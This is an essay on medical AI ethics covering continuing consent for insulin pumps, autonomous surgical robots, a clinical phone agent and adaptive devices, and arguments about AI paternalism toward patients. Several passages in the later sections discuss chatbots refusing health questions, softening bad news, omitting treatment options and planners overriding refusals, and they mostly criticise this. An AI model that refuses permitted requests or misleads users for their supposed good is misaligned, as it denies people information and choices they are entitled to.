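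Users can see their glucose level, its recent trend and how much insulin the pump has given, and alarms warn them of dangerous levels. They may not know why the algorithm chose a particular dose, but they can see whether their glucose stays in range. This lets them check the treatment's results for themselves, as INR tests do for a patient on warfarin, but with a new reading every few minutes. These readings depend on the sensor's accuracy, however. If the sensor reads too high, the pump may give too much insulin while the screen shows a safe glucose level. Users can check the sensor's reading with a separate finger-prick test.

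The user can stop the system by switching to manual control or disconnecting the pump. Insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours after either step. Someone with type 1 diabetes who stops insulin altogether can also become dangerously ill within a day, so a stop button is adequate only if the user has another way to take insulin and knows how to use it.

Choosing the glucose target also involves a value judgment. A lower target reduces long-term damage to the eyes and kidneys but raises the risk of low glucose, which can cause confusion or seizures. A person who drives for a living may reasonably want a higher target than someone who works at home. Consent to the pump should therefore cover the target, which many systems let the user change.

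Insulin pumps are probably the easiest case for continuing consent, because users get constant feedback and can act on it whenever they are awake, which is about two-thirds of the time.

### Surgical robots

A surgical patient under general anesthesia gets no feedback and can't stop the procedure. This matters little in most "robotic surgery" today, where the surgeon moves the robot's instruments from a console, but it matters more if the robot moves them itself.

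In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a robot that clipped and cut the tubes and vessels attached to pig gallbladders. One part of the system monitors the operation and gives instructions in words, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and another turns these into movements. If the gripper misses, the first part can give a correction. According to the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), the Johns Hopkins team trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations, some starting with deliberate mistakes so that it would learn to recover. A person can also correct the system by speaking.

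The robot succeeded on all eight gallbladders in the test without human help, but the organs were outside the body and the robot did only part of a gallbladder operation. Eight successes also don't rule out a high failure rate. A robot that failed 31 percent of the time would still succeed eight times in a row about 5 percent of the time, so it would be misleading to tell a patient that the robot has "a 100 percent success rate".

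Surgical robots trained on surgeons' demonstrations have since been tested on live animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on 849 demonstrations and had it try to remove the appendixes of four live rabbits. It succeeded in three. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped an arm before the learned program could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of follow-up.

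The robot used the camera image and the position of its instruments to update its movements five times a second. The surgeon told it which phase of the operation it was in, because its own estimate matched the surgeon's only about a quarter of the time. The surgeon could take back control at any moment. Before the robot could cut with electric current, it had to pass five checks, including two consecutive requests to fire, closed jaws on the cutting instrument and a separate lock controlled by the operator. The robot was also set to stop if an instrument pressed more than 5 mm away from its entry point. No instrument came close to this limit while the learned program was in control.

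The automatic limits matter because a person may react too slowly. The controller allowed instruments to move at up to 50 mm a second, so one could travel 25 mm in the half second a surgeon might take to respond. In the three completed operations, the robot applied current for only 3 to 4.6 seconds. "The surgeon can take over at any time" therefore does not fully describe how the patient is protected.

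MedTech Dive reports that Monogram Technologies said it had completed the first fully autonomous knee replacement with a robotic saw, on a patient in Ahmedabad, India, in a trial planned to cover 102 procedures. The robot uses CT scans to plan the cuts and mark boundaries around soft tissue, and a foot pedal operates the cutting in the autonomous version, according to Fierce Biotech's *Zimmer Biomet inks $177M deal for Monogram and its hands-free orthopedic robot*. Zimmer Biomet, which bought Monogram, calls this version "surgeon-guided fully autonomous" in *Three Things You Won’t Want to Miss* and says it is in clinical trials.

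Knee replacement is closer to a procedure with known steps, since a surgeon could show the patient the planned cuts beforehand, whereas the appendix robot chose its movements as it went along. Patients should hear what the robot does without a surgeon moving it, which decisions the surgeon keeps, and who will be in the room. The word "robot" doesn't tell them any of this. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes humanoid robots operating on two live pigs, but a senior surgeon controlled the operating robot from a console. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that surgeons still control operations in hospitals as of September 2026.

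### A clinical phone call

Dora, a voice agent from the British company Ufonia, telephones patients for routine consultations, most often after cataract surgery. It converts the patient's speech to text, classifies the answer and chooses what to ask next. At the end of the call, it recommends whether the patient should see a clinician. Ufonia checks the calls and returns the results to the hospital, where clinicians review every result for only some types of call.

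*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) assessed whether hospitals' use of Dora was ethically acceptable. Twelve NHS trusts had adopted Dora by then, and some of the researchers worked for Ufonia. In an earlier study, Dora flagged 94 percent of the cataract patients an ophthalmologist would have flagged and cleared 86 percent of those the ophthalmologist would have cleared. In another review, 445 of the 742 patients who completed a call no longer needed an appointment.

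The patient hears Dora's questions but can't see how it classifies the answers. If it mishears "it's not getting better" as "it's getting better", the patient may learn only that no appointment is necessary. The patient can end the call by hanging up. Clinicians have less control than the patient once they submit a list of names, because Dora can call 80 patients at once.

Kaas and colleagues concluded that patients had only a limited capacity to give informed consent to Dora, though the researchers treated accepting and continuing the call as implicit consent. Patients could opt out but didn't have to opt in. The researchers thought this might be acceptable because hospitals already provide many kinds of care without asking patients to opt in.

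Staying on the line is weak evidence of consent. A 76-year-old who has just had eye surgery may stay because they think this call is the only follow-up they will get. In that case, hanging up stops the program but may also end their care. The hospital could largely fix this by having Dora say at the start that it is an AI system, that it will help decide whether the patient needs an appointment, and that a person will call instead if the patient prefers. Someone should also ring the patient if the call drops.

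### Systems that change after the patient agrees

A locked system, which no longer learns once it reaches patients, can still give different doses on different days. A warfarin program might apply the same rule for years, changing the dose as the patient's INR rises and falls. An adaptive program keeps learning from new data, so the same INR could lead to a different dose next year.

Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, distinguish changes in an adaptive system's performance over time from differences between copies of the system. If each hospital's copy learns from its own patients, the copies will come to perform differently. A patient who returns to the same clinic, or moves to another hospital with the same product, may face different risks. An adaptive system can also suddenly lose something it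 learned, and attackers who corrupt its data can affect all its later decisions.

Hatherley and Sparrow don't think this affects consent when the system only advises a doctor. Where it helps deliver treatment, their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Informed consent may require patients to know the risks of the particular system that will treat them.
2. Those risks can vary with the version and the place.
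3. Manufacturers may be unable to say what the risks of a particular version are.
4. So it may not be possible to give patients all the information they need.

Training all the copies on pooled data would remove the differences between hospitals' copies, though the shared version may suit some groups of patients less well than a local one. The system would still change over time.

The argument is strongest against a system that can change without limit. If engineers set a maximum dose that the system cannot change through learning, and test each new version before patients receive it, the patient can agree to those limits without knowing every future version. The clinician then has to tell the patient the worst that could happen within those limits, as well as how well the current version performs.

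In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers get some updates approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. It also recommends, but does not require, that the manufacturer say whether software will install the changes automatically, whether they will differ between sites or patients, and how often to expect them. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's 2025 revision keeps the plan's three parts.

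One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer may retrain the monitor to give fewer false alarms, provided it doesn't miss too many more real emergencies. But the manufacturer needs to submit a new application before advertising that the monitor can now predict instability. In another example, the maker of software that helps doctors assess skin lesions needs to submit a new application before patients can use it directly.

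### When to ask the patient again

The FDA's plans determine when a manufacturer needs new permission from the regulator, not when a patient should be asked for consent again. The retrained monitor may miss slightly more emergencies in exchange for fewer false alarms. That could be a good trade for most patients but matter a great deal to one who is very afraid of a missed emergency. Conversely, the FDA would require a new application if the skin software began using a thermal camera, though many patients wouldn't care which camera it used.

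A better test for patients is whether the update changes something they relied on when they consented. The table applies this test to an insulin pump.

| Update | Ask again? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes a security flaw without affecting doses | No | The treatment is the same |
| Improves predictions, with fewer high and low readings | No, but tell the patient | The goal and limits are the same, and the risk is lower |
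| Sounds fewer alarms at night but misses slightly more lows | Yes | The balance between two kinds of error has changed |
| Raises the maximum dose | Yes | The pump can now do something the patient hasn't permitted |
| Adds glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose | Yes | This is a new drug |
| Sends urgent alerts to a call center instead of the clinic | Yes | Someone else now takes over in an emergency |

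Asking patients to consent to every update would be a mistake, because they would soon tap "agree" without reading. But small changes can add up to a large one. If each of ten updates raises the number of night-time lows by 2 percent, the total increase is about 22 percent (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22). The manufacturer should therefore compare each new version with the one the patient agreed to. Similarly, in the FDA's monitor example, retrained versions are compared with the original device.

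Patients also need a real option to refuse an update. If a company stops supporting the old version the day it releases a new one, a patient who refuses the update may be left with an unsafe pump. The company could keep the old version running long enough for the patient to arrange another treatment. It can't always do this if the old version is dangerous, but then it should tell patients plainly about the danger.

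Warnings about updates may not reach patients. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA wants users to learn from a device's labeling that the device contains machine learning and has an authorized change plan. The user of a home pump is the patient, but the user of a hospital device may be a nurse or technician, and the hospital would then have to pass the information on to the patient.

### What a continuing consent must contain

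These cases suggest six things that a patient and clinician have to settle before software takes over. Each one closes a gap that the others leave open. For the warfarin program:

1. The goal is to keep the INR between 2 and 3. Without a stated goal, the company could start adjusting doses to reduce clinic visits, and every dose might still be within the permitted limits.
2. The permitted range of actions might be a change of up to 15 percent in the weekly dose, with a fixed maximum. A goal alone would allow any dose that seemed likely to achieve it.
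3. The triggers for human takeover might be an INR above 4.5, any serious bleed or a missed blood test. A dose can be within the limits and still be wrong for someone who has started vomiting blood. The consent should name who takes over and how quickly.
4. The means of stopping might be a phone number and a button in the app, along with instructions about what to take until someone answers. Otherwise the patient can withdraw permission in theory but has no safe way of doing it.
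5. The duration might be six months. An arrangement with no end date makes the patient's silence count as agreement indefinitely.
6. The events that require renewed consent might include a new medicine, a planned operation, a change in what the patient wants or a major software update. Any of these could happen the day after the patient agrees, so an end date isn't enough.

(The figures are illustrative, and a clinician would set them for the patient.)

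A clinician could explain all this in a few minutes. Teach-back would help too, especially with a question such as "What would you do if the app told you to double your dose?" The patient should be able to recognize a dose that falls outside the agreement, though they don't need to predict the next one.

The same conditions would apply to a program that renews prescriptions, as in Utah's trials of AI prescribing. The conditions don't make a bad system safe, because a patient could agree to all six and still get poor treatment if the permitted range is too wide or nobody answers the phone.

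### A patient who cannot intervene

Suppose a patient will spend two days on a ventilator after heart surgery, and software will adjust the sedative to keep them calm. It reads their brain activity and blood pressure and changes the dose every minute. The patient can't monitor or adjust the dose. Because the software sets the dose, it also controls whether the patient is awake enough to object.

If the surgery is planned, the patient can settle most of the six conditions beforehand. They can agree to the level of sedation, a maximum dose and the blood pressure at which a nurse must take over. It is harder to arrange a means of stopping the treatment, because someone else has to do it. That person must be close enough to notice a problem, have the authority to stop the software and be able to give the sedative by hand. A nurse caring for two patients can probably do this, but one watching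 forty screens from another building probably can't. A relative who knows what the patient would want may be the right person to discuss treatment, but can't be expected to notice a failing pump overnight.

The nurse may stop the software or reduce what it is allowed to do, but shouldn't raise the agreed maximum merely because the software keeps reaching it. If the patient needs more, a doctor has to make a new decision, with the patient's surrogate if there is time. In an emergency, the doctor can act without consent under the ordinary exception, and should record doing so.

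Time limits also have to be shorter for a patient who can't complain. The team could review the arrangement every few hours and, when it is medically safe, lighten the sedation enough to ask the patient how they are. A half-awake patient who pulls at the breathing tube may be confused, so the movement doesn't necessarily withdraw consent, but it is a reason to check for pain and for a software fault. If the patient wakes, understands the situation and wants the software off, the earlier consent no longer covers its use, even if the software predicts that they would be glad to have continued.

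A patient who arrives unconscious after a car crash has not agreed to treatment that an AI delivers and adjusts. Doctors may still use the software if it is appropriate emergency care, but they then rely on the emergency exception or a surrogate's permission, and nobody should describe either as the patient's continuing consent.

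## Whether better predictions justify paternalism

A patient with atrial fibrillation turns down an anticoagulant. The AI planner estimates their risk of stroke without it at 4 percent a year, or about one in three over ten years (1 − 0.96^10 ≈ 0.34), and nobody at the clinic doubts the figure. The patient is awake, competent and able to object. But if planners forecast much better than patients do, it isn't obvious why the patient should make the final decision.

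### What counts as paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, offers three conditions. X acts paternalistically toward Y by doing something, or by failing to do it, if:

1. This interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. X does it without Y's consent.
3. X does it only because X believes it will make Y better off or otherwise serve Y's interests or values.

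A cardiologist who hides a drug in a patient's food meets all three conditions for paternalism: she interferes with the patient's autonomy, does so without consent, and acts for the patient's good. If she changes the patient's mind with good reasons, she hasn't interfered with their autonomy. A hospital that withholds an expensive drug to save money isn't acting for the patient's good. The patient doesn't have to object, since the second condition requires only that consent is missing. People can therefore treat a patient paternalistically without the patient noticing, which matters when software controls what the patient sees.

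In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill thought anyone could justifiably pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. A soft paternalist, in the philosopher Joel Feinberg's sense, may hold the man back long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist must let him, while a hard paternalist may sometimes still stop him.

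Mill also thought that when harm is likely but not certain, others should warn an adult but not stop them, because only the person taking the risk can judge whether it is worth taking. A risk of 4 percent a year is still uncertain harm, even if the estimate is perfectly accurate. On Mill's view, doctors should use a planner's better predictions to give patients better warnings.

Dworkin also distinguishes weak from strong paternalism. A weak paternalist interferes only when people choose means that will defeat their own ends, while a strong paternalist also interferes with the ends. A patient who dreads a stroke but relies on garlic to prevent one has chosen a poor means. A roofer who would rather risk a stroke than give up ladders has an unusual end, and only a strong paternalist would interfere with it. Other writers use "weak" to mean soft and "strong" to mean hard, as *Ethics of AI in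 Medicine* does.

### Therapeutic privilege

Doctors used to practice hard paternalism openly. Under the American Medical Association's 1847 code of ethics, patients were supposed to obey their physicians promptly and not let their own "crude opinions" interfere. In a survey published in 1961, about 90 percent of American doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In a similar survey in 1979, 97 percent preferred to tell them.

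Under therapeutic privilege, the law still lets a doctor withhold information if hearing it would itself seriously harm the patient. In *Canterbury v. Spence*, Judge Robinson accepted this for patients who would become too ill or distraught to decide rationally, but he rejected the "paternalistic notion" that a doctor may keep quiet because the patient might otherwise decline a treatment they need. The UK Supreme Court set much the same limit in *Montgomery*.

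A cardiologist could therefore wait until a patient has recovered from a heart attack before mentioning a shadow on their lung, but she couldn't hide a drug's bleeding risk just because an AI planner predicts that the patient will refuse the drug if told about it. AI may make it more tempting to withhold information for that reason, since a planner could learn which facts put which patients off.

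Therapeutic privilege also depends on a doctor's judgment that the information would harm a particular patient at a particular time. A developer who trains a chatbot to soften what it tells worried users hasn't made that judgment about any of them.

### Who acts when software interferes

Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, argues that a health app can itself be the paternalist. Dworkin's third condition requires a belief about the person's welfare, which software doesn't obviously have. Kühler proposes a small revision, under which an app can meet the condition by behaving as if it had a view of what is good for its users. He thinks an app does this when it steers them because its programming aims at better health.

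Kühler argues that choosing to install such an app doesn't mean consenting to every influence it has. In his example, an app analyzes someone's health data and drops certain foods from its suggestions. The user can't have consented to omissions they don't know about. He compares the app to a friend who has permission to give advice but hides good options because he thinks they wouldn't help the other person.

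A reviewer suggested to Kühler that the real paternalist might be, for instance, an insurer that makes patients use the app. Kühler replied that when parents tell an older child to watch a younger one, the older child is a paternalist even though the parents may be too. This comparison leaves out accountability, because parents can ask the older child to explain and expect the child to take some responsibility. Hofmann (2026), in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, points out that algorithmic paternalism has no "pater", or father, to question or hold accountable. In practice, it is more useful to trace each interference to whoever could have prevented it.

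| Interference | In the anticoagulant case | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a refusal | Staff leave dosing software running after the patient tells them to stop it | The hospital |
| Leaving options out | The planner never lists "no treatment", because patients who see it often choose it | The developer, or the hospital if it chose the settings |
| Setting a default | The prescription goes to the pharmacy unless the patient cancels it | The hospital |
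| Softening bad news | A chatbot tells a patient at high risk of a stroke that there is "probably nothing to worry about" | The model, if it picked up the habit in training; the developer, if it asked for reassurance |
| Declining to answer | A chatbot won't discuss stopping the drug and tells the patient to ask a doctor | The developer, or the state if a law requires it |

Whether each of these is paternalistic depends on why it happens. A planner may omit an option only because its training data seldom mentioned it. Nobody meant to protect the patient, so on Dworkin's definition the omission is a defect, not paternalism, though the patient loses the same choice. If the hospital discovers the omission and leaves it in place for patients' own good, the omission becomes paternalistic.

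Defaults are harder to classify because there has to be one. If the prescription doesn't go out automatically, the default is no treatment. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call it a nudge when someone arranges choices to steer people toward their own goals while leaving every option open. Dworkin doubts that all nudges are paternalistic in his sense, since many don't interfere with anyone's liberty or autonomy. He also discusses a narrower view, that a nudge limits autonomy if the person would reject its influence on learning of it and the nudge would then stop working. A clinic can apply this test by telling patients about the default and the reason for it. Telling them may not make the default much less effective. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked as well when people knew about it.

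When a chatbot declines a medical question, the developer may be protecting the user or itself. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, lists both preventing serious harm to users and protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" as goals. A refusal meant only to avoid a lawsuit isn't paternalistic, because it isn't done for the patient's sake, but it is no better for the patient than a paternalistic refusal.

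Doctors can also be paternalistic while believing that they are only following the evidence. Melissa McCradden and Roxanne Kirsch, of the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, call this algorithmic paternalism. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is infiltrating health care* quotes them as saying that paternalism can return "when AI is positioned as the highest form of evidence", with an all-knowing AI replacing the all-knowing doctor. In the hospital's interview *Does AI really know best?*, they recommend that doctors treat an AI prediction as one part of the medical evidence, tell families how it affected the recommendation, and combine it with the patient's values and goals.

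This is sensible up to a point, but a doctor shouldn't discount an excellent prediction just to limit the AI's influence. If the planner is much better than she is at predicting strokes, the patient needs to hear its estimate without her playing it down. The patient's control over what to do about the estimate protects against paternalism.

### The argument from superior competence

The argument for letting a planner overrule patients goes like this:

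1. The planner predicts the outcomes of treatment better than the patient or the doctor does.
2. What is good for the patient depends on those outcomes.
3. So the planner knows better than they do what is good for the patient.
4. Whoever knows better what is good for someone may decide for them.
5. So the planner, or someone acting on its advice, may decide for the patient.

The first premise is already plausible for some tasks. MAI-DxO diagnosed hard cases much more accurately than physicians did. Choosing treatment is a different task, but it would be unwise to make patients' authority depend on machines staying bad at it.

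However, a planner's accuracy for patients in general may differ greatly from its accuracy for patients who refuse. Suppose it recommends the anticoagulant to 1,000 people, and the drug is right for 900 of them by their own values. Of those 900, 5 percent refuse, perhaps because they misunderstood something. Of the 100 for whom the drug is wrong, 60 percent refuse, because many of them know something about their own lives that the planner doesn't. The number of refusals is:

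0.05 × 900 + 0.60 × 100 = 45 + 60 = 105

In this illustrative example, the planner is right about only 45 of the 105 patients who refuse, or 43 percent, though it is right about 90 percent of patients overall. A clinic that overrode every refusal would force the wrong treatment on more than half of these patients. If patients were equally likely to refuse whether the planner was right or wrong, it would be right about 90 percent of refusals. The case for overriding refusals therefore requires evidence of how often the planner is right when patients refuse, which the usual accuracy figures don't provide.

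A defender of paternalism could answer that a better planner would take refusals into account and recommend an override only when the patient's reasons didn't hold up. The clinic would then have to learn those reasons. The easiest way is to ask the patient, which would mean having the conversation that consent requires.

The second premise is true but incomplete, because what is good for a patient also depends on how much each outcome matters to them. Defenders can reply that AI will learn this too. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a system that predicts what incapacitated patients would want, and somebody could try to build one for patients who can still make their own decisions. It might even predict which patients who refuse treatment would later be glad that doctors had ignored their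 refusal, as Eyal imagined.

People adapt to what happens to them, so a prediction that a patient will later be glad of a treatment supports forcing it less than it seems to. Suppose a patient with cancer refuses chemotherapy. If doctors forced the treatment, the patient would be glad a year later to be alive. If doctors accepted the refusal, the patient would spend a good last summer at home and be glad of that. Both predictions could be correct, and they support opposite decisions.

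Some philosophers also think that making one's own choices is part of a good life. Mill wrote that a person's own way of arranging their life is best because it is their own, whether or not it is the best in itself. London and Heidari point out that AI researchers who represent someone's well-being as a single number assume that every part of a life fits on one scale and that trading any part for another is acceptable in principle. Anyone who rejects those assumptions won't accept a calculation in which a lower risk of stroke simply outweighs the loss of control over one's body. Defenders of paternalism can fairly reply that someone who dies of a preventable stroke also loses every later choice, so interfering now can sometimes protect a person's autonomy in the long run.

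The fourth premise is the weakest. An accountant might know much better than her client how to invest the client's savings, but she isn't allowed to move the money without permission. The philosopher David Estlund answered experts who claim authority because of their expertise with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The premise also isn't specific to AI, so if it were true, medical specialists would always have been entitled to overrule their patients.

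The law professor Thaddeus Pope discusses the "best judge argument" against paternalism, that people should decide for themselves because they know their own interests best. Opponents of paternalism who rely on this argument alone have a weaker case as AI planners improve.

### The best case for limited paternalism

Few philosophers who defend paternalism would let the better-informed party decide everything. Dworkin defended a limited form in a much earlier article, also called *Paternalism*. Dworkin argued against Mill that interference can be justified in a significant range of cases. He had in mind choices that are dangerous and hard to reverse, and he thought that rational people might accept some restrictions in advance, as insurance against their own lapses. The philosopher Sarah Conly goes further in *Against Autonomy*, where she defends coercion on the ground that people often choose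 poor means to their own ends. Drawing on both, a defender could replace the fourth premise with a narrower one:

- Someone who knows better may override a person's choice if it threatens serious and irreversible harm and defeats that person's own lasting aims, provided that no smaller interference would prevent the harm.

Suppose a patient with bacterial meningitis very much wants to live and understands that they will probably die without antibiotics, but refuses them out of a fear of needles. The injection takes seconds. A nurse has talked the patient into one before, and the patient was grateful afterward. A planner could predict with near certainty that they would be grateful again. Letting this patient die to respect their autonomy seems perverse, and most people would probably want the doctor to give the injection.

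But this case doesn't clearly need hard paternalism, because an overwhelming phobia can make a refusal less than voluntary. In *Re MB* (1997), a woman had agreed to a caesarean but panicked at the needle, and the English Court of Appeal held that her fear had temporarily taken away her capacity to refuse. Without the phobia, the patient in the example is an adult who has thought about the injection and doesn't want it. The argument for force then depends entirely on how much is at stake, and it would apply equally to a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood.

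Patients who fear their own lapses can also plan for them. Someone with a needle phobia could, while calm, authorize the clinic to give injections even if they later panic. This would be real consent, within limits the patient chose.

Even if a doctor may occasionally override a competent patient, it doesn't follow that a planner should recommend it. Pope says that Beauchamp and Childress defend individual acts of hard paternalism but not policies. A doctor who overrides one patient makes an exception and has to answer for it. If a planner recommends overrides, it applies a rule to everyone who fits it, so one mistake in the rule could affect thousands of people, and staff at every hospital could blame the planner.

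Forcing treatment on a patient also affects the outcomes the planner predicted. An anticoagulant works only if the patient takes it for years, and nobody can reasonably supervise every dose. Patients who hear that a clinic ignores refusals may stop going there. Overriding a refusal is most likely to work for a single quick treatment in an emergency, when doctors have the least time to check whether the refusal was as firm as it seemed.

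### The argument from incomprehension

A harder argument reaches much the same conclusion from soft paternalism alone:

1. A choice is informed only if the person understands what they are choosing.
2. No patient understands an AI planner's plan.
3. So no patient's choice about such a plan is informed.
4. Soft paternalism permits others to override choices that are not informed.
5. So soft paternalism permits others to override every patient's choice about such a plan.

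This is troubling because most opponents of paternalism agree that bystanders may stop the man at the bridge. If AI has put every patient in his position, people who defend the right to refuse treatment would have to give it up.

The argument depends on two different meanings of "understand". No patient can follow how an opaque planner arrived at its plan, but an informed choice requires only a substantial understanding of the treatment, which patients can have without knowing how the planner works. Similarly, the man at the bridge doesn't need to understand metal fatigue as long as he knows that the bridge will probably collapse.

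The argument for treating people against their will would also invalidate the consent of everyone who agrees to treatment. A patient who accepts the anticoagulant understands the planner no better than one who refuses it, so the acceptance would be equally uninformed. By the same reasoning, nobody could make an informed choice about surgery under general anesthesia, because scientists still don't fully understand how general anesthetics work.

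We return to the argument from superior competence if we reply that this doesn't matter because the planner is usually right and the clinic should follow its plan whatever the patient says. That reply relies on the same weak premise about authority and no longer concerns what patients understand.

The fourth premise overstates what soft paternalism permits. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Feinberg's view, others may step in to give a person information or point out a mistake in reasoning, but must respect the person's choice if it is then voluntary. Stopping someone briefly also differs from operating on them, so doctors may not force even a safe operation on someone whose refusal is based on a mistake.

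The case is harder when patients lack a fact that does matter, such as the reason for an unusually low dose. A patient who insists on the usual dose may be making a mistake that no explanation could correct. But the bystander at the bridge holds the man to tell him something, whereas the cardiologist has nothing more to tell once she has told the patient everything known about the dose and the planner. The patient is then knowingly taking a gamble, and the cardiologist, who can't explain the dose either, is no better placed to decide for them.

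Kühler thinks opacity weakens the case for soft paternalism by AI. If an app can't turn its results into reasons that people understand, it can do little to make their choices more autonomous. Blind trust in the app may even infantilize them.

### Checking, waiting and asking someone else

The argument from incomprehension gives doctors good reason to slow down when a patient may have misunderstood. If a patient refuses the anticoagulant because they think it is rat poison, the cardiologist should correct the mistake before accepting the refusal. Similarly, an insulin pump that requires confirmation before delivering ten times the usual dose is like the bystander at the bridge, because the user has almost certainly mistyped.

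Kühler found it hard to imagine how a health app could check whether a user's choice was autonomous enough. Hofmann replies that AI systems can check whether people have understood the key facts before they decide, and can adapt the information to them. Current language models can clearly do this, since they can run a teach-back exercise, though that exercise tests whether people understand the facts, not whether they choose voluntarily.

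A delay gives the patient time to reconsider and the clinic time to find another cardiologist to review the plan. How long it should last depends on how risky it is to wait. The patient's 4 percent annual risk of stroke works out to about 1 in 1,300 per week (0.04 ÷ 52), so waiting a week for a second opinion is reasonable. If the patient is already having a stroke, an hour's delay could leave them permanently disabled, and the doctor may have only a few minutes to find out what the patient understands.

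A clinic could abuse these measures. If only the patients who refuse treatment have to pass a test, wait a week and see a second doctor, some will give in just to end the process. The clinic should check just as carefully that patients who accept treatment understand it, since some of them are making mistakes too. It should also tell patients in advance when the delay will end. Once patients have shown that they understand the treatment and still don't want it, soft paternalism gives no further reason to interfere.

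### What developers tell their models

Patients may encounter AI paternalism most often in a chatbot's answers, which depend partly on rules the developer wrote. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the *Model Spec* and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. One reason it gives is that "we value human autonomy and intellectual freedom".

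The *Model Spec* contains a small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers can change and a larger set of defaults that they can. The hard rules mostly concern things like catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaking the law. Truthfulness is a default that only an explicit instruction can override. A patient can ask for a gentler tone, but the model isn't supposed to distort the facts about their prognosis on its own judgment that they are fragile. This is stricter than therapeutic privilege, which lets the doctor make that judgment.

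OpenAI also promises never to use system messages (instructions that users normally don't see) to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise doesn't cover a hospital that builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model and instructs it to be reassuring.

OpenAI has been more cautious about health advice. The February 2025 version of the *Model Spec* included a rule to "provide information without giving regulated advice". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists this rule at "developer level", so a clinic that built a product on the model could relax it, but a patient using the product could not. A blog post by phosseini describes one of OpenAI's examples, in which a user reports feeling dizzy. The model should mention possible causes, such as dehydration or low blood pressure, and suggest seeing a professional, but should not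 attempt a diagnosis.

Someone with a doctor loses little under this rule, but someone without one gets a list of possible causes and a referral they can't use. Whether that is paternalism again depends on OpenAI's motive. That motive could easily be mixed, since the word "regulated" suggests a concern with licensing law as well as safety.

OpenAI has never simply refused to discuss health. When social media posts claimed that it had banned medical advice, the company replied that ChatGPT's behavior "remains unchanged", as Roth reported in *No, ChatGPT hasn’t added a ban on giving legal and health advice*. More recently, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*, it has described good health answers as ones in which the model recognizes when it needs more context, explains uncertainty without overstating confidence, and helps people understand when to seek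 care. These aims are compatible with soft paternalism but not with any stronger form.

Anthropic favors autonomy more explicitly in the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude. When someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude is supposed to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favor autonomy. Anthropic also rules out white lies, so Claude may choose a compassionate way to give bad news but may not comfort a patient with something false.

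Both companies' documents therefore largely reject hard paternalism toward adults. They describe intended behavior, however, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the *Model Spec* requires. Patients can also recognize a refusal more easily than an omission. If a chatbot declines to discuss stopping an anticoagulant, the patient knows to ask elsewhere, but a patient who is never told that no treatment is an option probably won't know to ask.

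### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

In 2025, Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board reprints in BSRB's *Examples of State Regulation on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Act covers only therapy and psychotherapy, so it wouldn't affect a planner that recommends anticoagulants. Nobody may offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Those professionals may not allow AI to:

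- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- communicate therapeutically with clients;
- generate treatment plans or recommendations that the professional hasn't reviewed and approved;
- detect emotions or mental states.

Under the Illinois Act, a client can't waive any of these bans on AI therapy by consenting. Consent matters only when a therapist records or transcribes a session and uses AI for tasks such as keeping notes. The client must then agree in writing, after learning what the AI is for, and can withdraw that agreement. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent.

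The Act fines providers up to $10,000 per violation but doesn't fine their clients. It exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. One of its stated purposes is to respect "individual choice and access to community-based and faith-based mental health support". A depressed person in Illinois may therefore confide in a priest with no clinical training, but no company may offer them a chatbot as a therapist.

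The ban seems to fit Dworkin's definition of paternalism. It takes an option away from adults who would agree to the treatment, and its main stated purpose is to protect them from unqualified providers. Dworkin would call it impure paternalism, because the state restricts providers to protect a different group, their clients. The fit is imperfect because he requires that the person's own good be the only reason, and legislators may also have wanted to stop misleading advertising or protect therapists' jobs.

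Supporters can describe the same ban as a product safety rule. States don't let companies sell cars without brakes, even to buyers who would sign a waiver. Most people can't judge the quality of a therapy chatbot, especially during a crisis. On this view, Illinois is doing what governments already do when they license doctors or require a prescription for an anticoagulant.

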